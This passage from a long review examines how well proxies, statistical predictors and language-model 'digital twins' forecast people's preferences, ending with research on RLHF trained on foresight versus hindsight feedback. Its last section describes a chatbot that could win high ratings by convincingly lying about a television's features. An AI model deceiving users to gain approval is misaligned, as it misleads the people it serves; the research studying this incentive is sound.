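Slips also complicate claims about how often experiences change what people want. Before each survey period, Li and colleagues asked participants to name a new experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect. After 17.5 per cent of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least 3 points on the 7-point scale. These changes averaged 3.64 points, though the 3-point cutoff guarantees an average of at least 3.

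These are large changes for two weeks, but the figure doesn't show how many of them the events caused. Some ratings would have changed that much anyway because of a bad mood or a careless answer. The fairest comparison would be with similar ratings by people who had experienced nothing special. Participants also picked the preferences that they expected the event to affect, so the share would probably be lower for preferences chosen at random.

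Li and colleagues used the results to create simulated users whose preferences sometimes change after a life event, and tested whether AI models could detect the changes. One user likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, but after becoming a chief executive she prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The models had to pick which of five replies she would now like best. When a preference had changed, all 25 models chose the reply that fit the old preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong replies.

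This resembles projection bias, except that the models relied on a user's past tastes rather than their own. The best model was right 52.8 per cent of the time, but some errors may have been unavoidable. A real chief executive might enjoy philosophical questions more than ever after a day of giving orders, and nobody could know without asking her. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 percentage points.

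## Predictions made for someone else by relatives, doctors and statistics

When a patient can't speak for herself, someone else has to decide on her treatment. In most US states, doctors turn to a proxy, either someone she named in advance or her next of kin. The proxy should choose what she would have chosen, a standard ethicists call substituted judgement. To do this, the proxy has to predict what she would want, and researchers have tested such predictions for decades.

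Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether the proxy was right, so they use imagined illnesses. In one scenario, the patient has had a major stroke and has spent months in a coma on a breathing machine, and the doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake up. The patient says whether she would want the staff to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and the proxy separately guesses her answer.

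In this design, the proxy has little need to guess the consequences, because the scenario states the illness and the outlook. A proxy who answers wrongly has usually misjudged what the patient would want.

### How often proxies are right

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well proxies predict patients' treatment choices. The studies covered 151 scenarios and compared 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. Proxies were right 68 per cent of the time, and those chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin. Doctors did worse than proxies in several studies, according to the same researchers' *How should treatment decisions be made for incapacitated patients, and why?* (2007).

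Even 68 per cent may overstate how much proxies know about the individual, because some wishes are so common that a stranger could guess them. The table uses figures for 200 pairs from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*. The last column gives the score of someone who always guesses the more common answer.

| Choice after a stroke | Proxy was right | Always guessing the common answer |
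|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Only five of the 200 patients refused the drug in the first scenario, and proxies predicted one of those refusals. In a fourth scenario, about a more complicated kind of trial, proxies agreed with patients no more often than expected by chance.

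Couples who have lived together for decades also mispredict each other's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over to predict their partners' end-of-life preferences, and compared the predictions with the partners' own answers. Nearly 95 per cent of participants would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover, but only 81 per cent correctly predicted their partner's answer. 42 per cent were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner.

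More than 80 per cent of participants thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Their confidence had some basis, since those who felt they knew these wishes very well averaged about half a correct answer more on three questions about treatment than those who felt they didn't.

### Whether talking about it helps

The 2006 review found that proxies who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate. Other evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) collected studies that included scenarios about dementia or similar conditions, and the proxies' median accuracy was 71 per cent. In one of these, a 1998 study of 300 pairs led by Sulmasy, the odds of a correct guess were 1.89 times as high if the patient had spoken about end-of-life care in detail. For a proxy who would otherwise be right 60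 per cent of the time, that would raise accuracy to about 74 per cent. But in a study of 2,750 pairs led by Moorman, discussion made proxies less likely to say they were unsure but no less likely to be wrong.

Patients and proxies who choose to talk about dying may understand each other better anyway. Martins, Sousa and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (2022) by randomly assigning 58 pairs in a Portuguese palliative care service. Half of the pairs went through the patient's written wishes with a doctor for 40 to 50 minutes. The others spent the time discussing the patient's symptoms.

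A month later, agreement about resuscitation had risen from 72 to 83 per cent in the discussion group and fallen from 66 to 62 per cent in the other group. Agreement rose on 8 of the 12 questions in the discussion group and on 3 in the other, but with so few pairs the differences could be due to chance. The second test was also partly a test of memory, since proxies in the discussion group had heard the patient's answers a month earlier, yet about one in six of them still got resuscitation wrong.

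Some proxies may know the patient well but misunderstand what the illness is like. Clayton and colleagues' review includes a trial in which every proxy who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia correctly predicted what the patient wanted, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. The trial had only 14 pairs, so it can't reliably show how large the effect is.

### How long a treatment wish lasts

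Patients' own answers also change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that together questioned 5,711 patients at least twice each. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or a treatment wish. An earlier review, cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, found that most patients' wishes were stable and about 30 per cent changed.

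The way Murali and colleagues count changes explains part of this. They count a patient as unstable if she ever gives a different answer, so researchers who ask more often will find more instability. The man in the earlier example has settled views but gives the wrong answer by mistake 10 per cent of the time. If researchers ask him twice, his answers will differ 18 per cent of the time, but if they ask him seven times, the most in any of these studies, at least one answer will differ from the rest 52 per cent of the time.

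Each extra round of questions adds about 7 percentage points for this man. Murali and colleagues found the same average increase per round in the 15 better studies, and no clear effect of how long a study lasted. Either random slips or passing moods would produce this pattern.

Slips can't explain every change, because some changes were related to what was happening to patients. In one study, people who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. When researchers asked terminally ill patients every 12 hours about their will to live, it rose and fell with the patients' health and emotions.

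Some wishes about care are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80 per cent gave stable ratings of the importance of being comfortable, staying independent, keeping out of hospital, improving their quality of life and supporting those close to them, but only 61 per cent did so for extending life. A proxy could therefore be fairly sure that a patient would still want to be comfortable, but less sure how much the patient would still want to extend life, which is the wish that matters most for resuscitation.

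### An advance directive is also a forecast

A person can write an advance directive, which records the treatments she wants or refuses in case she later can't decide. This should spare her relatives from having to guess her wishes. But if she writes it while she is healthy, she has to guess what illness will be like.

Healthy people tend to expect life with a serious illness or disability to be worse than people living with it report, as in the dialysis study described earlier. A woman who refuses dialysis in her directive because she expects to be miserable may be making that mistake.

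People can also be wrong about where they will want to die. Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, cites a report that many healthy Americans didn't want to die in a hospital or nursing home, whereas 90 per cent of dying patients preferred dying there to being cared for by their families. However, most of those patients were already in hospital, and people who strongly wanted to be at home may have gone home.

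The woman might instead refuse dialysis because her faith forbids it, or because she doesn't want her family to spend its savings on her. Her directive is then an instruction that doesn't depend on how she would feel on dialysis. Evidence that most patients cope well would give her doctor a reason to question a forecast that she would be unhappy, but not this instruction. He can tell whether her directive is a forecast or an instruction only if she wrote down her reasons or someone asked her in time. Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise, instead of relying on wishes recorded long before.

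Knowing what a patient wants doesn't guarantee that their medical record will reflect it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched the wishes they had expressed only 30.2 per cent of the time. Better predictions would not have helped these patients, because they had already said what they wanted. The hospitals needed a reliable way to record those wishes, which is a planning problem.

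### Predicting from what most patients want

If proxies often do no better than someone who guesses the common answer, a computer could do the guessing. In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tried a crude rule that ignored everything about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. In the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and proxies 78.4 per cent.

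Judging by the proxies' score, these scenarios were easier than average. Many also gave the outlook in words rather than numbers, so the researchers had to decide, for example, that the rule should predict a refusal when a patient was "unlikely" to wake up.

Two methods with equal scores can also make very different mistakes. Suppose 78 of 100 patients would refuse a life-saving treatment and 22 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about the 78 and wrong about the 22. Proxies might also be right 78 times, about 66 of the patients who would refuse and 12 of those who would want treatment. Following the proxies would let 10 people die against their wishes instead of 22, but it would also mean treating 12 people who didn't want it. In this invented case the proxies know something about the individual patients, and a doctor who used both sources could do better than with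 either alone.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed refining such rules into a patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to link treatment wishes to traits such as age and education. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the first machine-learning version. They trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss people in the same European survey that Meier and colleagues used, to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The first model used only demographic data, the second used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added richer data on personal preferences.

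All three models were more accurate than participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time. In Meier and colleagues' sample of couples, 63.3 per cent wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, always guessing yes would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, and the best model would have improved on that by only about 7 points. Partners could also answer that they had no idea, and counting this as a mistake would make them look less accurate than if they had been forced to guess.

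### Predictors that use a person's own words

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal thought it would fail to respect patients even if its predictions were accurate. A devout woman may refuse a ventilator for reasons she has thought about all her life, but it seems wrong for doctors to withdraw one because 80 per cent of women her age would refuse it.

In 2024, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personalised predictor. They proposed training a language model further on material such as a patient's emails, medical records and interview answers, then asking it what she would choose. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and colleagues (2026) answer their critics but report no test of their own, because they haven't finished a detailed prototype. They cite Starke and colleagues' result as encouraging, although that model learned from survey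 answers and not from anyone's writing.

One objection is that a language model can't understand why a patient wants something. Earp and colleagues reply that it still helps to know whether a patient would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows exactly why. A model could also offer a reason that people can check, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Earp and colleagues would use the prediction alongside the family's judgement, preferably with the patient's advance consent.

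In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that such an email makes the predictor pointless. If the patient wrote down what he wanted, his family should read it themselves, and see when he wrote it and whether he was joking. If he wrote nothing relevant, the model will use patterns from other people's writing but still sound like him, so his family may mistake the result for his own view. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and source.

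This is a strong argument for showing families the evidence. It is less convincing as an argument about accuracy, because much of what people write is only indirect evidence of what they would want. Two hundred remarks about hating to depend on others might together predict quite well that a patient would refuse treatment, even if none of them mentioned hospitals. A search tool would leave a tired relative to work out what the remarks imply. No one will know whether a model would do this better until someone tests it on patients who can say what they want.

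Relatives seem open to the idea. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using predictors, but wanted to control how doctors used them. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided based on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

### Borrowing someone else's experience

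People can also use others' reports to make predictions for themselves. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a short profile. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. Participants still believed the profile would be the better guide.

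The stranger had an advantage, because she had met the man. Her report also included things that a profile leaves out, such as whether he listened. But it helps only as far as the two women's tastes agree. Suppose a person's enjoyment is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal part that is independent of other people's. If the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variation in enjoyment, the average report of n strangers correlates with her own enjoyment at

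ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Shared part of the variation | One stranger | Ten strangers | Very many strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

A toothache is probably close to the first row, and an evening of experimental jazz may be close to the last. When tastes differ that much, even thousands of reviews are little help in predicting whether one listener will enjoy the evening, and she would do better to ask a friend who likes the same records. General reports also can't show which of two friends would enjoy a spare ticket more.

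Borrowing other people's reports should also fail when those people differ from the person deciding in a way that matters. Someone considering dialysis will probably learn more by asking patients how they live with it than by imagining it herself. But she won't hear from those who stopped treatment and died, and patients who have adapted may have forgotten how hard the first months were. When an experience changes what people value, as parenthood may, the person deciding also has to choose whether to judge the result by her own standards or by those of people who have been through it.

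### A stated wish and a later want

A proxy who scores 68 per cent has matched 68 per cent of patients' answers about imagined illnesses. Suppose that one in five of those answers would reverse once the patient was really ill, and that reversals are equally likely whether the proxy guessed right or wrong. The proxy would then match what the patient wants when ill 61 per cent of the time (0.68 × 0.8 plus 0.32 × 0.2, because some wrong guesses become right), and even someone who predicted every questionnaire answer correctly would match only 80 per cent.

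Researchers building a predictor have to choose which of these wants it should match. A team planning one for resuscitation asked on a BMJ blog whether to train it on the resuscitation orders patients had or on the ones they would have wanted. Earp and colleagues would sometimes put a patient's deeper values ahead of the choice she would make. For example, they would give her an injection that she would have refused only because she was terrified of needles. That may be the right aim, but it means her own answer on a questionnaire is no longer enough to show whether the prediction was correct.

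One proposal is to study people who are close to losing the ability to decide, and to compare predictions of their wishes with what they say shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. This would better capture what people want when they are ill, though a patient who recovers may not see things as she did before or at the worst point. Someone in a permanent coma will have no new wants, so a proxy can match only her earlier wishes. But a woman with advanced dementia may still enjoy her meals and reach for her daughter's hand, and a proxy could predict every answer she once gave on a questionnaire without foreseeing either.

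## Tests of language models that imitate particular people

Earp and colleagues have not yet tested their personalised predictor on patients, but other researchers have tested similar models on thousands of survey participants. They put a record of one person, such as a long interview or several hundred survey answers, into a language model's prompt and tell the model to answer new questions as that person would. They then compare the answers from this "digital twin" with the person's own.

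For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey on politics, religion and family life, and answered them again two weeks later. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first version of the interview study, simulations of the participants built from their interviews reproduced their answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own.

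Those data were not public, so Toubia and colleagues collected a public dataset. In three rounds, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions, including personality scales, reasoning tests and well-known experiments on judgement. About two weeks after the third round, they answered 88 of the questions again. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first twins built from these records scored 71.7 per cent, or about 87.7 per cent of the participants' own consistency.

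Twins can also use records collected for another purpose. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins from an existing German population survey, and their accuracy was of the same order as that of twins with purpose-built records.

### How the ratio can flatter

The 85 and 87.7 per cent figures are both ratios. Twin-2K-500 reached 87.7 per cent by dividing the twins' accuracy, 71.7 per cent, by the 81.7 per cent accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. Dividing this way is partly justified, because nobody can predict careless slips. But the ratio is measured from zero, even though a forecaster who knows nothing about a person scores well above zero.

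A later version of Park and colleagues' study shows how much this matters. It used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 and counted how often each twin chose exactly the same answer as the person it imitated. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

| Method | Answers matched | Ratio to people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed between the commonest answer and people's own consistency |
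|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing the most common answer to every question would give a ratio of 75 per cent without telling any two people apart, and random guessing would give 44 per cent. The best twin in the table closed two thirds of the gap between 75 and 100 per cent. That is a real success, but "92 per cent" makes the remaining error look smaller than it is. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data first.

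A ratio can exceed 100 per cent. Always predicting yes would score 110 per cent for the person in the earlier example who says yes at random nine times in ten.

The Twin-2K-500 score is more generous still, because it gives credit for near misses. On any question with a numerical scale,

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − real answer| / range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A forecaster who always answers 4 can't score below 0.5.

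### New questions for the same people

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) registered their plans in advance and invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely people were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. Accuracy in the table includes credit for near misses. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

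| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of about 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119, but the model beat them by 0.105 without any information about the person. The difference between the results with the full record and those with the demographic facts could be due to chance. If people were as consistent on these questions as on the repeated ones in Twin-2K-500, a model given no information about the person would have had a ratio of about 90 per cent.

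The record helped more with telling people apart. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins would rank two people correctly about 56 per cent of the time, slightly below the 59 per cent for people's forecasts of their own feelings.

Relative accuracy can improve in this way while absolute accuracy hardly changes. Peng and colleagues' clearest example is a measure of how much people felt they lacked control, for which the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

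One reason for the weak results is that the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers, the ones it gave with no personal information. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less from person to person than the real answers did. On average, a full twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale away from the default answer and 25.2% away from the answer of the person it imitated.

The records may also have lacked much of the information needed to predict people's answers. Peng and colleagues gave the same full records to a conventional statistical model and trained it on other participants' real answers to each new question. Even with 650 people's answers in training, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The best version of the twins reached 0.232 without being given anyone's answers to the new questions. Much of what made people's answers differ was therefore either missing from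 their 500 earlier answers or impossible to foresee, like a careless slip.

### Matching the average without knowing the person

A model can match a group's average preferences without predicting which person wants what. In this invented example, four people rate a week by the sea from 0 to 10. One set of digital twins gives the same four ratings as the people but matches them to the wrong individuals, so its average is still correct. The other set rates the week two points too high for every person, so its average is wrong but it ranks the people correctly.

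| | Real rating | Shuffled twins | Twins that are too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Dev | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Correlation with real ratings | | 0 | 1 |

A travel company could use the shuffled twins to decide how many rooms to reserve, since their predictions have the right average and spread. But they wrongly predict that Ana would go to the sea and Dev would stay at home. Although the other twins overstate demand, a friend with one spare ticket could rely on them to pick Dev.

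Wang and colleagues found that the twins' answers in the Twin-2K-500 results looked almost as if they had been shuffled between people. In one experiment, people chose between the same options described either as gains or as losses. The wording changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations on average and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins seemed to reproduce the effect. Wang and colleagues then compared each person with others who had read the same wording, to check whether the twins also reflected differences between individuals. The correlation between a person being above average in that group and their twin being above average was 0.003.

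Across 12 such experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins predicted the wrong direction for the average effect. Low correlations arise partly because one answer to one question is a noisy measure of what a person thinks, but the same noise affects anyone who tries to use the twins instead of asking people.

Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now old. Wang and colleagues therefore tried six models on a task that should suit twins better: predicting how American Democrats and Republicans rate each other and how they think the other party rates them. A person's party matters a great deal here, and the models' predictions reflected this. The average correlation was 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.222 for the much newer GPT-5.4. In the Qwen family of models, the correlation fell slightly from the older version to the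 newer one. Both newer models came closer to the real group averages than their predecessors.

Sometimes even the twins' average answer is wrong. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested other models on the Twin-2K-500 questions, including one about whether to accept a vaccine that carries a risk of its own. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse, but only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of twins did so across the five models with reported figures. The twins tended to give the textbook answer, which is to accept. A clinic planning for refusals would do better to use last year's records than the twins' answers.

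Overall, Zhang and Ma's twins scored between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent, about the same as the original twins. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than random. Correlations across one person's answers to different questions were much higher, but those are easier to achieve. Nearly everyone rates a free lunch above a parking fine, so a model can use what people in general like to predict quite well which things one person will rate higher or lower.

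### When a personal record helps

A person's record improves a model's predictions more when it contains something close to the question being asked. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 young American smokers who were trying to quit or planned to soon. Each smoker had rated ten text messages for the quality of their content and for how much they would help with cravings and with quitting. The digital twins, which were language models imitating each smoker, received a profile of the smoker and the ratings for seven messages, and predicted the ratings for the other three.

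The best twins matched the smoker's exact rating on a five-point scale 45 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on what the smoker was rating. Other methods did so at most 39 per cent of the time. When Han and colleagues merged the ratings into positive, neutral and negative, the twins were right 66 to 75 per cent of the time, which could be accurate enough to avoid sending people messages they find useless.

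However, none of the other methods took a smoker's own earlier ratings as input. Some people rate everything "very good" and others rarely give high ratings, so a simple rule that repeats each smoker's usual rating might have closed part of the gap. If it closed most of the gap, the twins' advantage would have come more from matching how each person uses the scale than from predicting which messages they like.

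A long record can also be of little use. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the errors. For people with very high or low scores, the predictions often stayed near the middle. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's personality scores instead of the posts, it turned them into consistent answers fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so the main difficulty was inferring personality from the posts. All of the models were old when the study came out, and newer ones may infer more from the same posts.

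This probably explains much of the difference between the encouraging results of Park and colleagues and the disappointing ones of Peng and colleagues. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects as varied as hiring algorithms and luxury goods, which the earlier questions often didn't cover. The two studies also used different models and scores, so this can't be the whole explanation.

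Interview and survey answers did not help Park and colleagues' twins predict people's choices with real money at stake, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29 with those answers and 0.27 with demographic facts. Predicting the group's average choice gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The twins tended to make the choice that earned the most money. For a helper who cares about what people choose, this failure is more worrying than a wrong answer about confidence in Congress, because the interviews had described each person's values at length.

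### Predicting what someone will want later

Very few studies test whether a model that imitates a person can predict what that person will want later. Most hide some of the person's survey answers and have the model fill them in, which tests whether it can infer what the person thinks now.

Some studies do include a delay. Peng and colleagues collected their new answers a few months after the original records. Park and colleagues also scored their twins against answers from two weeks later, and the methods ranked in the same order. But people probably don't change much in two weeks. When the questions are entirely new, nobody can tell whether a twin missed a change of mind or had misjudged the person from the start.

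The closest test uses a panel of Dutch households who answer surveys year after year. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) built twins of panel members from their answers before 2023 and used them to predict the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. On one set of regularly repeated questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of the 2023 answers with no personal information. It matched 50.7 per cent with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1 per cent when it also had a summary of the person's past answers and the most relevant of those answers in full. The best result from any model was 53.6 per cent.

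The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike, and for people whose answers were common. They reproduced the overall pattern of answers best for politics, religion and family, and worse for leisure and social life. The friend's holiday is a question about leisure, so a twin might predict quite well how he will vote next July but predict poorly whether he would rather walk or swim.

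Even this study doesn't show whether twins can predict a change. For the regular questions, Jia and colleagues built the twins from one-off surveys on other subjects, so the twins did not have the person's previous answer to the same question. A stricter test would supply that answer and compare the twin with a rule that predicts no change. If 80 of 100 people repeat last year's answer, the rule is right 80 times. A twin that is also right 80 times adds nothing unless it identifies some of the 20 who changed. Li and colleagues' example of the chief executive who stopped liking philosophical questions came from a test of this kind, but the users were simulated.

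Zhang and Ma tested whether twins respond to the date, using surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic. They told the models when the person was answering and what was happening at the time, and in some versions gave a past date or made-up events. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but this hardly affected their predictions. One model, Gemma, was between 78.4 and 78.8 per cent accurate in every version. The models may have been ignoring the date, or people's answers may have depended little on it. Either way, telling a twin the current date won't necessarily make its answers fit that date.

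### Whether models already know what people value

Another debate about prediction began after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers who worried about advanced AI had long argued that it would be very hard to specify what people value in a form a machine could use. GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions much as a sensible person would. Some people concluded that this problem was nearly solved, since a program could use the model to determine which of two outcomes was better.

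Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known of those researchers, replied that the hard part is making a system pursue what people value, not predicting their judgements. He had always expected a superintelligent system to predict, for instance, whether a person would give something a thumbs up. In his view, a system has to represent people's values before it can pursue them, but an accurate representation doesn't make it act on them, just as a swindler may understand what his victim wants without trying to provide it.

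His opponents answered that a usable standard for telling good outcomes from bad ones had been missing and now existed. They said they had never accused him of expecting AI to misunderstand people. One critic objected that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would call that progress. The reply was that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the details, while a system built around a language model can draw on the model's knowledge at every step.

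This dispute is mainly about what an AI system would try to do. Both sides accept that a capable system could predict what people in general approve of, and the twin studies give little reason to doubt that. But someone who knows only this is like the forecaster in Park and colleagues' study who always gives the most common answer. That forecaster can tell the woman that her friend would rather not be soaked or robbed on holiday, but not whether he would prefer the mountains or the sea.

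What is typical also depends on where people live. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict how satisfied people were with their lives, using data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points on a scale that goes up to 10, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression fitted to part of the data. When income, health and similar facts were held constant, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, depending on the country, but the models mostly put countries within half a point of the United States. These models were fairly small and are now old, but a model trained mostly on text by people in rich countries may well make predictions that wrongly assume everyone shares those people's values.

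Yudkowsky's claim was about a superintelligent system. Greater intelligence would help a system infer more from a record, but it would not supply facts that the record lacks. If the friend hurts his knee in May, an interview from the previous July won't include the injury. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that even a system that correctly predicts every thumbs up would need further assumptions to work out whether he enjoys what he approves of, or would still approve after thinking it over.

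### Progress on stated goals

AI systems have meanwhile become much better at tasks that someone has already specified. The *Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

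An agent that hands in nothing scores zero on the Remote Labor Index, while always giving the most common answer scores 59.3 per cent on Park and colleagues' survey. Comparing 41.3 per cent with the twins' 72.8 per cent therefore doesn't show that AI predicts what people want better than it completes projects.

Comparing the rates of progress is also unfair. The agents gained 38.8 points in 13 months. On the survey, always guessing the most common answer scores only 20.2 points below people's consistency with their own earlier answers, so no twin could gain 38.8 points from that baseline without predicting people's answers far more accurately than people repeat them.

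A better comparison is between older and newer models on the same kind of prediction. Twins built from Park and colleagues' interviews scored 85 per cent of people's own consistency in the first version of the study, which used the older model GPT-4o, and 87 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers removed some survey questions between versions, so the newer model may not explain even that two-point gain. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the score by a further 4 points. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but got their best overall results with GPT-4.1. So far, better models seem to have improved predictions about individuals only a little, and better information about the person has helped at least as much. Freelance projects are different because the client writes down most of what the agent needs to know. When an agent fails, it is usually because it lacks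 skill, and newer models are more skilled.

Nobody seems to have measured the difficulty of both prediction and planning on the same projects. Researchers could do so by asking clients to judge the work when they receive it and again a year later. The agent has planned badly if a client rejects a new kitchen design because the doors don't open, whereas the brief was a bad forecast if the kitchen matches it but the client has come to hate the kitchen a year later.

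At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, most projects would fail before the client had time to change their mind. In the holiday example with a 0.4 chance of a swap, better planning was worth more than a better forecast as long as plans succeeded less than 84 per cent of the time. By that arithmetic, an agent that does freelance work still has more to gain from doing what the client asked than from predicting what the client will want next year.

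## AI systems that learn from forecasts or change what people want

AI developers often train their systems on people's ratings, many of which are partly forecasts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a language model's answers. The developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

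Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which television to buy and rates the conversation as soon as it ends. She hasn't seen the television yet, so her rating depends partly on how good she expects it to be, and that expectation comes from what the chatbot just told her. She will give bad advice a high rating if it sounds good. Her rating is foresight feedback, because she gives it before she knows the consequences. If she rates the advice after watching the television for a month, she gives hindsight feedback.

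### Rating advice before and after the purchase

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of training on the two kinds of feedback. It defines the foresight value of advice as the benefit the user expects, given what she believes when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world, which doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input.

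Suppose a television is worth 1 to the woman if it has the 8K screen she needs, and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot has left her 95 per cent sure that it does, but the real chance is 10 per cent. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A more convincing lie would raise that television's foresight value but not its hindsight value.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. Each customer, played by a language model, saw three versions of a product and had one absolute requirement. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features, so the customer had to ask about them before buying one version or nothing. The customer's true utility was:

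- −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement
- 0 for buying nothing
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

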